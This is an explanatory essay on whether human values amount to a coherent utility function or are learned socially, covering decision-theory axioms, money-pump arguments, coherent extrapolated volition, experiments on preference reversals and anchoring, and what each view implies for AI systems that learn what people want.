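# Whether human values are a coherent utility function or are learned socially, and what this means for AI that learns what people want

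## What the question is and why it matters for AI

Value learning is an approach to AI in which a system works out what people want from evidence, such as their choices, their words or their ratings of its answers. The alternative is to write a goal down in advance, but nobody has managed to write one that covers everything people care about. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a reference page on a forum for AI safety, Daniel Dewey suggested the method in 2011. Dewey worried that a system that learns to collect a fixed reward would keep collecting it even where the reward differed from what people value. He proposed giving the system a set of candidate goals, each with a probability that the system updates as it watches and interacts.

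Suppose a household assistant assigns probability 0.7 to its owner wanting quiet evenings and 0.3 to her wanting company. Inviting guests scores 0 if she wants quiet and 10 if she wants company, while staying in scores 5 if she wants quiet and 1 if she wants company. The expected scores are 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 for inviting guests and 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 for staying in, so the assistant invites nobody until it learns more.

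The sum makes sense only if one of the guesses can be right. Perhaps the owner wants quiet when she spends time with quiet friends and company when she spends time with sociable ones, and wanted neither before she met them. Or perhaps she has one more complicated goal that takes her friends into account and covers all of these cases. So before designing an AI to learn what people want, we have to ask whether there is a fixed answer for it to find.

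The essay series *Value Learning* defines ambitious value learning as trying to give an AI "the correct utility function", meaning the right assignment of numbers to outcomes. If human values don't form a coherent utility function, there is no correct one to learn, and designers need some other account of what the system should be learning. If they do, AI still wouldn't automatically be safe. Shah (2018) points out in *What is ambitious value learning?* that a system could act on its estimate of the function too early, or meet situations unlike the ones it learned from.

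Researchers mostly proceed without settling this question. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. They built the sample from four much-cited papers on training models with human feedback, a method that maximises a reward by design, so the 87% is more representative of that branch of the field than of the whole. They also report that 53% of the papers treat values as static, but this figure deserves little weight because their annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad say that when researchers agree on aligning AI with "human preferences", some of the agreement is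 only verbal, because they rely on an intuitive understanding of the phrase.

Some researchers consider the gap harmless. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, who assume they can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving hard philosophical questions about human values. That assumption may be right about catastrophe, but it is less helpful for an assistant that acts for one person over many years. Such an assistant has to treat some of her wishes as what she really wants and others as passing, and it can't do this without some view of what her wishes are.

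### The terms, and one example

A woman grows up in a village where everyone must feed strangers who come to the door. She moves to a city, and ten years later she no longer feels obliged to feed strangers.

A **value** is something a person cares about that guides their choices and judgements. For example, a woman who values feeding strangers might cook for them and think badly of a neighbour who turns them away. Under this definition, a value can be inborn or learned, and it may or may not be consistent with the other things she cares about.

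A **norm** is a group's shared standard for which behaviour is acceptable, usually backed by approval and disapproval. A villager could reluctantly obey the norm of feeding strangers without holding the value. Professions have norms too. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a hospital where nurses may learn to put patient advocacy first and physicians accurate diagnosis, while both follow common principles such as respect for the patient's autonomy. An AI that pooled the preferences of everyone on the ward could miss the difference between the nurses' and physicians' priorities.

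A **preference** is a ranking of one option over another, stated or shown in choice, such as tea over coffee. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this a thin concept because it leaves out why one option ranks higher. Two villagers might both rather cook for a traveller than go to bed, one from duty and the other because she is lonely. Their preferences match until a good inn opens next door. The dutiful villager then no longer feels obliged to cook and can go to bed, while the lonely one still wants her guest. An AI that had recorded only their rankings could not predict this difference.

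A **utility function** assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers options with the higher expected number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains where the numbers come from using three holidays. You like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers in that order record the ranking, but they don't show how far apart the cities are in your preferences. You can measure this with a lottery ticket that sends you to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If you would be equally happy with a sure trip to Bangkok or a ticket with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾.

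The scale is arbitrary, so the numbers 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent the same preferences equally well. The numbers summarise only one person's rankings, so they don't show whether you would enjoy Cardiff more than your neighbour would. Preferences are **coherent** when a single utility function can represent them. One condition is that they never form a cycle, such as preferring Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff and Cardiff to Amsterdam.

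A **reward function** is the signal that trains a learning system, in a brain or a machine. When a parent praises a child for sharing her toys, the praise makes her more likely to share again. The child may grow up wanting praise, wanting her friends to be happy, or wanting to be generous when nobody is looking. The same praise could lead to any of these, so what a system comes to want can differ from the signal that trained it.

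AI researchers often blur this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several things that the word "reward" stands for in the literature: how desirable a state is in itself, a biological signal that promotes learning, a hint that steers a system towards something else, and a way of marking out a goal. There is a mathematical difference as well. In the usual setup, the utility of a whole course of events is the sum of the rewards at each moment:

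U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s is the situation at a given moment, a is the action, and T is the last moment. Each term depends only on the situation and action at that moment. Whether it is good to give a friend ten pounds today may depend on a promise made last week, but a reward of this kind can't reflect the promise unless a designer has included it in the description of today's situation. A utility function over whole histories can take the promise into account because the history already contains it.

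### Three claims in one sentence

"People have a utility function" can mean at least three things, and writers slide from one to another.

The claim that human values are a coherent utility function can mean that some utility function describes a person's choices. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls this the behaviouristic reading, on which utilities merely represent an agent's preferences, and he finds it mostly among economists. Nothing in the person's head has to correspond to the numbers, just as a thrown ball follows a parabola without solving an equation. The claim is empty without some limit on the form of the function because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, a function can give a score of one to exactly the sequence of actions that the person took. Such a function can fit any behaviour, but it is useless for predicting the next choice. The interesting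 version of the claim is that a reasonably simple function fits people's past choices and will keep fitting their later ones.

Saying that a person has a utility function can also mean that their brain computes one and acts on the result. Okasha calls this the mentalistic reading, which treats utilities as psychologically real, and says it is found mostly among philosophers. He argues that it is better for describing what people do, but that the behaviouristic reading remains indispensable for saying what they ought to do. If the mentalistic reading were true of people, an AI learning what someone wants would be looking for something definite, and its guesses would be right or wrong just as guesses about someone's blood pressure are.

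The claim can also mean that people would arrive at a utility function after ideal reflection. Li distinguishes revealed preferences, which show up in what people do, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. A smoker who buys a packet every morning but wishes she didn't has a revealed preference for smoking and an ideal preference against it. The best-known proposal along these lines is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025) describes it as having an AI predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, and build its own utility function from the desires that converge. People could arrive at a utility function through such reflection even if they now contradict themselves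 daily and have nothing like a table of utilities in their brains.

Evidence for any one of these claims is weak evidence for the other two. For example, an economist can fit a curve to people's supermarket purchases without learning how their brains make choices. A psychologist who finds that people contradict themselves during an afternoon's experiment still doesn't know what they would conclude after years of thought.

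An objective is **platonic** if it exists in full before anyone learns or discusses it, as Plato held that the perfect circle exists before anyone draws one. A utility function in the brain would be platonic with respect to the AI that studies it. An objective can also be coherent without being platonic, just as two people can negotiate a perfectly consistent contract that did not exist before they negotiated it. Stuart Armstrong's research agenda, the subject of a Future of Life Institute podcast, is an example. It synthesises a person's partial preferences into an "adequate" utility function, which is closer to drafting a contract than to discovering a function that already exists.

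People who reflect on their values under ideal conditions might be discovering those values or creating them. If everyone who reflects long enough reaches the same conclusion, whatever route they take, it is natural to say that the answer was there all along. If a person's conclusion depends on the order in which she reads books, then her reflection is creating the answer, and an AI that guides her reflection is helping to create it.

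### Where a value comes from and whether it fits the rest

Whether human values are learned from others and whether they are coherent are separate questions, though people who argue about human values often treat "learned from others" and "incoherent" as the same criticism. A monk may take every value he has from the rule of his order and still rank any two options without contradicting himself. Inborn drives, meanwhile, can conflict. A thirsty hiker who finds a bear at the only stream is drawn to the water by thirst and kept away by fear, and she learned neither from her culture.

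Someone with conflicting motives can still be coherent in the technical sense. If the hiker always gives way to fear when the bear is close and to thirst when it is far away, a single utility function can represent her choices. She is incoherent only if her rankings are inconsistent, for instance if she prefers waiting to drinking, drinking to leaving, and leaving to waiting, while the options themselves stay the same.

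So showing that the woman learned her duty in the village does not by itself refute the utility-function view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard decision theory concerns how a person's attitudes cohere and sets aside which desires are appropriate. Her utility function could give enormous weight to what the neighbours think. I think Smart and colleagues overreach when they write that anyone who adopts preference optimisation must at least believe that values are individual, rational, static and reducible to a single scale.

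Their use of "static" is more justified, since a method that infers one function from years of behaviour has to assume that the function didn't change during that time.

### Four accounts of the same woman

If people have a coherent utility function, the woman's stayed the same while her circumstances changed. If people learn their values from one another, her values changed when the people around her did. A third account is that people pursue a single hidden goal of finding their lives meaningful, in which case she always sought meaning and came to find it in new things. If innate drives (sources of reward or aversion that evolution built in, such as hunger or the wish to be liked) determine what people value, her drives stayed the same but became attached to new things.

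The claim that nothing in her utility function has changed has a distinguished precedent in economics, though it may sound forced. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. One of their examples is a person who hears good music and comes to want more of it. They give her an unchanging utility function U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. Appreciation takes time and skill, and past listening builds the skill. An hour of music therefore gives a practised listener more appreciation, so she listens more even though her tastes have not changed.

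The same analysis works for the woman from the village. Suppose she has always wanted security and good standing. Feeding strangers brought her plenty of both at home, but it brings little of either in a city where travellers eat in restaurants and the neighbours don't notice.

Sending her back for a month might not settle whether her values changed or only her circumstances. If only her circumstances changed, she should feel the duty again as soon as she steps off the bus. If her values changed with the people around her, the duty should return slowly or not at all. But Stigler and Becker could also explain a slow return by saying that her skill as a host had declined from lack of use. They concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

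The accounts still imply different things for an AI to do. Suppose a traveller writes to ask for a meal and a bed, and the woman's assistant has to draft the reply. If her utility function never changed, everything she did in the village is evidence about what she wants now, once the assistant corrects for her changed circumstances. If her goal is meaning, or if her drives explain her behaviour, the assistant should work out what she used to get from hospitality and ask whether hosting the traveller would give her that today. If her values changed with her company, the village years are mostly evidence about what she used to want, and the assistant should rely on recent evidence. An assistant she talks to every day is also part of her company, so it should be careful about its own influence on that evidence.

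## The view that people have a coherent utility function

A utility function can describe the woman from the village only if her preferences obey certain rules. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out those rules in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The theorem they proved is the main reason to think that a sensible person has a utility function.

### The axioms and the theorem

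The theorem is about lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with only one outcome. Write X ≽ Y when a person likes X at least as much as Y. Write X ≻ Y when she strictly prefers X, meaning that X ≽ Y is true and Y ≽ X is false. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the four rules, or axioms, as follows:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. She can compare any two lotteries, though she may find them equally good.
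- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for any probability p between 0 and 1. If she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss for tea or water to a coin toss for coffee or water.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. Nothing is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

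The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

One half of this is easy, because numbers are always comparable and their order is never circular. The traveller from earlier illustrates the other half. She likes a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. Given the other axioms, Continuity guarantees that some such chance exists. If we offer her a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, Independence lets us replace Bangkok with the lottery she likes equally well, so the coin toss is worth the same to her as a ½ × ¾ + ½ × 0 = ⅜ chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. We can reduce any lottery over the three cities to a chance of Cardiff in this way. She prefers a higher chance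 to a lower one, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms. People who think preferences do, or should, satisfy them have to argue for that separately, usually by showing what happens to someone who violates them.

### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 with three possible contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate will give up $500 for a higher title, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she won't give up $1,000 for one, so she prefers C to A. Each preference is reasonable on its own.

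Suppose she holds A and the dean charges $1 per swap. She pays to exchange A for C because she prefers C, then pays to exchange C for B, and then B for A. She is now $3 poorer and holds the contract she began with, and the dean can repeat the swaps. No utility function can represent her preferences, since it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

This version works only on someone who considers each offer without looking ahead to the next. If she knows the whole sequence in advance, she can reason backwards from the end. She knows that if she swapped C for B, she would then pay to exchange B for A, leaving her with A and less money, which she likes less than C. So she pays $1 to exchange A for C and refuses the next swap, keeping a contract she prefers to the one she had.

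Gustafsson gets round this by having the dean ask for money at the start. For $1 he will go away and leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, he will offer to exchange A for C. She foresees that she would accept C, so when he offered B she would be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. Her choice at the start is therefore between B and keeping A for $1. She prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so she pays, even though she knows she could keep A for nothing by refusing every offer.

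Another argument against cyclic preferences doesn't need a trader. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has grown sceptical of money pumps, imagines someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples. One ticket gives her an apple or a pear on a coin toss, and another gives her an orange or some grapes. The first ticket looks better to her because she prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes. But the second also looks better because she prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so she has reason to choose each ticket over the other.

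Evolution gives a reason to expect that creatures mostly avoid cyclic preferences. An animal that kept leaving the stream for the berries, the berries for the shade and the shade for the stream, without stopping to drink, eat or rest, would not live long. People probably don't often do the equivalent when food, money or safety is at stake.

### What the money pump leaves open

Even if cyclic preferences are irrational, a person must satisfy all four axioms to have a utility function, and Thornley thinks the argument fails to establish Completeness.

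Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. If she liked them equally, she should prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she doesn't, Thornley says she has a **preferential gap**, which means that she neither ranks one above the other nor ranks them equal. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the egg and the album equal numbers and the egg plus a dollar a higher number, so she would have to prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album.

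A trader might try to exploit the gap. He offers her the album for the egg, and she may accept because she doesn't prefer the egg. Then he offers the egg back for the album and a dollar, and she may accept that too, which would leave her with the egg and a dollar less. But she can avoid this by never taking anything worse than something she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she won't accept the egg and a dollar less, and keeping the album doesn't go against any of her preferences. Thornley shows that this policy protects her from every money pump of this kind if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards.

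Gustafsson agrees that the simple version of this trap doesn't force her to lose money. But he holds that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational too. He also assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what she can still get. Thornley's policy breaks this rule because it makes her choices depend on what she gave up earlier. The dispute is therefore about whether a rational person may let the past affect her choices. It is hard to see why she shouldn't, since people remember what they turned down and try not to end up with something worse, without being thought foolish.

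This matters for value learning because many human choices resemble the one between the egg and the album. Someone deciding between a career abroad and living near her parents may stay undecided even if one option came with an extra £100 a year. An assistant that must give each option a number will treat her indecision as a near-tie, and could then choose an option because of the £100. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume Completeness, so a person with incomplete preferences can resist those arguments too.

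A person with cyclic preferences can avoid losing money in a similar way. Carlsmith imagines someone who notices a money pump coming, picks the option she would choose if offered all three at once, and sticks to it. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to keep to a plan that conflicts with your later preferences, but Carlsmith is unconvinced. He adds that people rarely meet anyone who can take them through a full cycle of trades, so the money they would save by becoming coherent may be small.

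Becoming coherent also has a drawback. If the job candidate breaks her cycle by settling on A, she has to override her preference for an extra $1,000. If she settles on C, she has to override her preference for a better title at slightly lower pay. Carlsmith argues that she really has these preferences, and that saving a few dollars may not be worth giving one up.

Gustafsson needn't disagree with this. He says the argument isn't meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful, and that it is irrelevant how likely anyone is to meet such a trader. His conclusion is about what rationality requires of people, not how many of them comply. He also holds the agent's preferences fixed throughout the sequence of trades. So even if the woman's preferences changed when she stopped feeding strangers in the city, as she had in the village, that doesn't show that her preferences are cyclic.

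### Why any behaviour maximises something

The function that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, which gives a score of one to exactly what an agent did, is easy to write down. If h is a complete history of the agent and its surroundings, then

U(h) = 1 if h is the history that actually occurred, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

Even a robot whose arms twitch at random maximises U. So does the job candidate who pays $3 to end up with contract A.

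A utility function can reasonably score histories as well as outcomes, since people do sometimes care about what happens along the way. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, gives the example of an airline announcing that it has money-pumped you, since you paid to fly out and back and are home again with less money. This doesn't worry you, because you wanted the trip. A function that scored only where you end up would count the trip as a loss.

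So the claim that people maximise a utility function has content only if we restrict what the function can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* describes a setting where only the final state has value. An agent moves from state to state, each action has a definite result, and there are no rewards along the way. The value of a state S at time t is then the value of the best state S′ that the agent can reach from it in one step:

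V(S, t) = max V(S′, t+1)

Suppose a person can enter a hallway by the east or west door, then go to either the canteen or the library. If she cares only about which room she ends up in, and prefers one, she should go to that room whichever door she used. If she always goes to the canteen from the east door and to the library from the west door, her behaviour doesn't fit any utility function that depends only on the room and ranks one room above the other. A function that also depends on the door can easily fit her behaviour, but we learn nothing about her from that fit.

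Sometimes it is right to add such details to an outcome. Gustafsson describes a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look like a cycle, but they aren't one if staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering makes him a coward and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome doesn't, because these are then different outcomes. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. A person may reasonably care about being a coward, so that difference counts.

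Under this rule, we have to decide what it is reasonable for someone to care about before we can say whether she is coherent. For instance, we might count feeding a stranger while the neighbours watch as a different outcome from feeding one when nobody will know. The woman's behaviour then fits a single function more easily, but the function depends on the people around her, and an AI would need to know about them before it could use the function to predict anything.

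### Coherence after reflection

Some people doubt that anyone has a coherent utility function today but think one would emerge if people thought hard enough. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known.

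Yudkowsky extends this from simple facts to much larger changes, including people becoming more like the people they wish they were. His proposed AI would also model how people would influence one another as they grew, because someone who made all her decisions alone in a padded cell would become a different person. The proposal therefore allows people's values to depend on one another, and requires only that their wishes eventually converge.

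Yudkowsky expects difficulties in working out what people would want on reflection, and he names three measures of them. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would complain whether or not she got the banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Yudkowsky accepts that any given human is "inconsistent under reflection", and he wants the AI to act only where people's reflected wishes are clear and agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it would stop and call a programmer if the results were too chaotic.

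A later description, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, considers what the AI should do if people would still disagree after reflection. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings to them. The method could therefore succeed without finding a complete utility function for humanity, or even for one person.

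Arbital says that if the method found no agreement at all, the designers probably chose a silly way to extrapolate and should think again. That makes it hard to test the claim that people's values converge, since a failure would count against the designers' method first. Arbital does acknowledge that if every reasonable method failed, we would need a different notion of helping people.

Convergence would be easier to believe in if we knew how it happened. *Value systematization* suggests one way this could happen, in which people come to see their existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Someone who has objected to a polluted river, a felled wood and a new motorway may come to think of herself as an environmentalist, and then object to things she never used to notice. The essay describes a trade-off between simplifying values and preserving existing ones. Utilitarians,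 who care mainly about maximising welfare, have greatly simplified their values and accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant.

This process could make one person's values more coherent, but it gives little reason to expect two people to end up with the same values, since they may start with different ones and care about simplicity to different degrees. It may also apply only to some parts of life. *Value systematization* notes that people feel a strong urge to systematise their morals but hardly any to systematise their taste in food.

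Carlsmith suspects that talk of values "on reflection" often assumes what it needs to show. When people who are used to thinking about agents with utility functions meet a human who doesn't seem to have one, they say it must be hidden inside her, like a tree inside a seed. Unlike a seed, which has a fairly definite tree to grow into, someone deciding whether to become a nun or an engineer may be able to grow into either.

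### Building a function out of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had argued that an observer can't tell what a person wants from behaviour alone. Armstrong's 2019 research agenda therefore looks for preferences in the models people use to think about particular situations, and it doesn't require people to have a hidden utility function. For example, someone imagining a party might picture herself standing alone by the wall and think she would rather be at home. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it compares a few things within one imagined situation and doesn't cover the rest of her life.

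An AI following the agenda would collect many of a person's partial preferences, put them on a common scale, weight them, and add them up. It would also collect her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be less shy. It could ask short hypothetical questions to learn what she would prefer in situations she hasn't considered. The questions have to be short, because a long series might change her values as well as reveal them.

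Suppose an AI gives a woman's preference for a quiet evening a weight of 3 and her preference for inviting guests a weight of 2, so a quiet evening scores higher. But she also wants to become more sociable, and the AI responds by halving the weight on quiet to 1.5, so inviting guests now scores higher. Both sets of weights give her a coherent utility function. The choice between them depends on how much her wish to be more sociable should count against her wish for quiet, and we can't determine that by adding up the weights.

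Armstrong accepts this kind of choice as long as the function avoids terrible outcomes. A deeper objection is that some partial preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. A person who has never thought about whether she would prefer tea or coffee at a meeting next month might imagine a large coffee and a small tea, and choose the coffee. If the question had been worded differently, she might have imagined a small coffee and a large tea, and chosen the tea. Armstrong answers that her general tastes, and her views about how to settle such questions, will often decide the matter. That is plausible for tea and coffee, which she has drunk many times, but less so for choices unlike any she has faced.

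### How consistent are people's choices?

Experiments can test whether a utility function fits what people choose now, but they must deal with the problem that some function fits any behaviour. The economist Sydney Afriat showed how in 1967. He considered a shopper who chooses bundles of goods at different prices, and assumed that she prefers more to less and that her tastes stay fixed. If she buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the one she bought at least as much. If the other bundle would have left her with money to spare, she reveals that she strictly prefers the one she bought. Afriat's theorem is that a single utility function that ranks more above less fits all her purchases if and only if these revealed rankings never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

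For example, suppose a shopper has £10 to spend on apples and bread each day. On Monday apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday apples cost £2 and loaves £1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. She could have bought Tuesday's basket for only £8 on Monday, so Monday's choice reveals that she strictly prefers Monday's basket. But she could also have bought Monday's basket for only £8 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's choice reveals the opposite.

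Afriat also proposed an index of how serious such contradictions are, based on how far we would have to shrink the shopper's budgets to remove them. If we count only what she could have bought for £8 or less, neither day's purchase reveals a strict preference, so her index is 8/10 = 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1.

In 2014 Choi, Kariv and colleagues used this index in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, a study of 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, people divided a budget between two accounts at a given exchange rate, knowing that each account had an even chance of being the one that paid out. Their average score was 0.881, which means that, on average, shrinking their budgets by about 12% would remove the contradictions in their choices. Simulated people who chose at random averaged about 0.66. People whose scores were one standard deviation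 higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, though the study couldn't show that consistency made them richer.

This is good evidence that a utility function roughly describes how most people divide money between two accounts in one sitting, but much weaker evidence about the rest of their values. People faced the same sort of choice in every round, so they could do well by sticking to a simple rule, such as dividing the money evenly.

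People are less consistent when experimenters ask for the same preference in two different ways. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bets and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 173 students pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet in each pair had a high chance of a small prize, and the other had a low chance of a large prize. The students chose between the bets and later put a price on each one separately. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

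In a **preference reversal**, a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they rejected. For example, a student might choose a safer bet over a long shot, yet price the long shot at $5 and the safer bet at $4. If those prices are what the bets are worth to the student, the preferences form a cycle, because the student prefers the safer bet to the long shot but also prefers $5 to $4.

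In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Grether and Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals. One of their pairs of bets offered either a 35/36 chance of winning $4, with a loss of $1 otherwise, or an 11/36 chance of winning $16, with a loss of $1.50 otherwise. They paid one group according to its decisions, in case earlier participants hadn't bothered to think, but the reversals persisted. Members of that group chose the safer bet 99 times, and in 69 of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. They chose the riskier bet 174 times and put a higher price on the safer one in only 22 of those cases.

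The most troubling experiments for the utility-function view come from *Coherent Arbitrariness*, which Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec published in 2003. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay for it. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

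Their answers still made sense relative to one another. More than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one. In another experiment, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. An arbitrary number set the general level of their answers, and they adjusted sensibly from there.

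Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Anchoring and Cognitive Ability* (2010), Bergman, Ellingsen and colleagues replicated the effect for products, though it was weaker in people who scored higher on a reasoning test. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. When Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment for *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), they found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. So arbitrary numbers probably affect what people say they would pay, but less than the keyboard experiment suggests.

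Even a modest effect changes how we should read a high consistency score. If someone can take a starting point from an irrelevant number and then answer consistently, her consistency doesn't show that she had a preference before the experiment began. Choi and colleagues' participants may have brought their attitudes to risk with them, or formed them in the opening rounds and kept to them. Their consistency scores would look much the same either way.

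### Error or no preference

Defenders of the utility-function view can reasonably reply that a person can have definite preferences and still make mistakes when she reports them, just as a thermometer can misread the temperature slightly. She may be tired, misread a question or get a sum wrong. On this view, an AI should treat each choice as a noisy measurement of her preferences and average over many choices.

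Simple noise doesn't explain preference reversals well. If people made errors equally often when choosing and when pricing, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, whichever bet they really preferred. Grether and Plott counted 69 of one kind and 22 of the other. Someone defending the coherent utility view therefore has to argue that one of the methods is biased, and there is evidence for that. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman compared people's prices with their choices between each bet and a fixed sum of money. They attributed about two-thirds of the reversals to people overpricing the long shot, and only a tenth to circular preferences. An AI that knew about this bias could correct for it, and should perhaps rely more on what people choose than on the prices they name.

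Practice also makes people's choices more consistent. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), Chu and Chu tested the money pump by trading against people who showed reversals. Most of them stopped reversing after losing money for a few rounds. The trading results fit two explanations. These people may have noticed a mistake and gone back to what they had really preferred, or they may have had no firm ranking and made one up because not having one was losing them money.

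An experimenter could tell these apart by varying details that shouldn't matter, such as an arbitrary number or the order of the questions. If people have a preference and make random errors, their average answer should stay roughly the same, and they should make the most mistakes when the options are close in value. If they are making up the preference as they go, their average should change with these details, and paying them to be careful shouldn't remove the differences between groups. A bias can also shift the average, but an experimenter should be able to measure the shift and correct for it. Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option also helps. Someone who makes errors about two nearly equal options should at least lean towards the improved one, whereas someone with a preferential gap may not.

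An AI could also show a person the conflict and ask her to resolve it. Arbital discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences run in a circle. If she would give the same answer however the AI explained the problem, the AI has probably found what she wants. If her answer would depend heavily on the explanation, the AI would be choosing her topping, and Arbital suggests falling back on something simpler, such as letting her pick her own topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

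## The view that values are learned from other people

If the way an AI explains someone's circular preferences can affect which pizza topping she gets, other people's explanations may already have shaped much of what she values. Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, argues in a 2023 essay on the computational anatomy of human values that most of our values are concepts we absorb from our culture, largely through language. He thinks these values are only loosely tied to innate drives such as hunger. He warns that the theory goes well beyond what science has established and almost certainly contains mistakes, but he believes its core is true.

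Sotala had already proposed in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, roughly its estimate of how much reward to expect. Millidge also proposes an explanation of where these representations come from.

### How a child comes to care about fairness

Millidge thinks children acquire concepts such as fairness as part of their **world model**, the part of a learning system that represents and predicts its surroundings. For example, a girl at a birthday party might see a boy take two slices of cake. Another child shouts "That's not fair!" and an adult makes him put one back. She hears the same words when someone won't get off the swing, and when her brother stays up later than she does. If her brain groups these scenes under one concept, it can better predict what people will say and do next.

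Neuroscientists have good evidence that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns at least partly by prediction. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting text. Millidge points to studies that found similar patterns in these models and in the brain's language areas. But a concept learned by prediction doesn't yet motivate anyone. The girl may know exactly what people will call unfair without minding unfairness.

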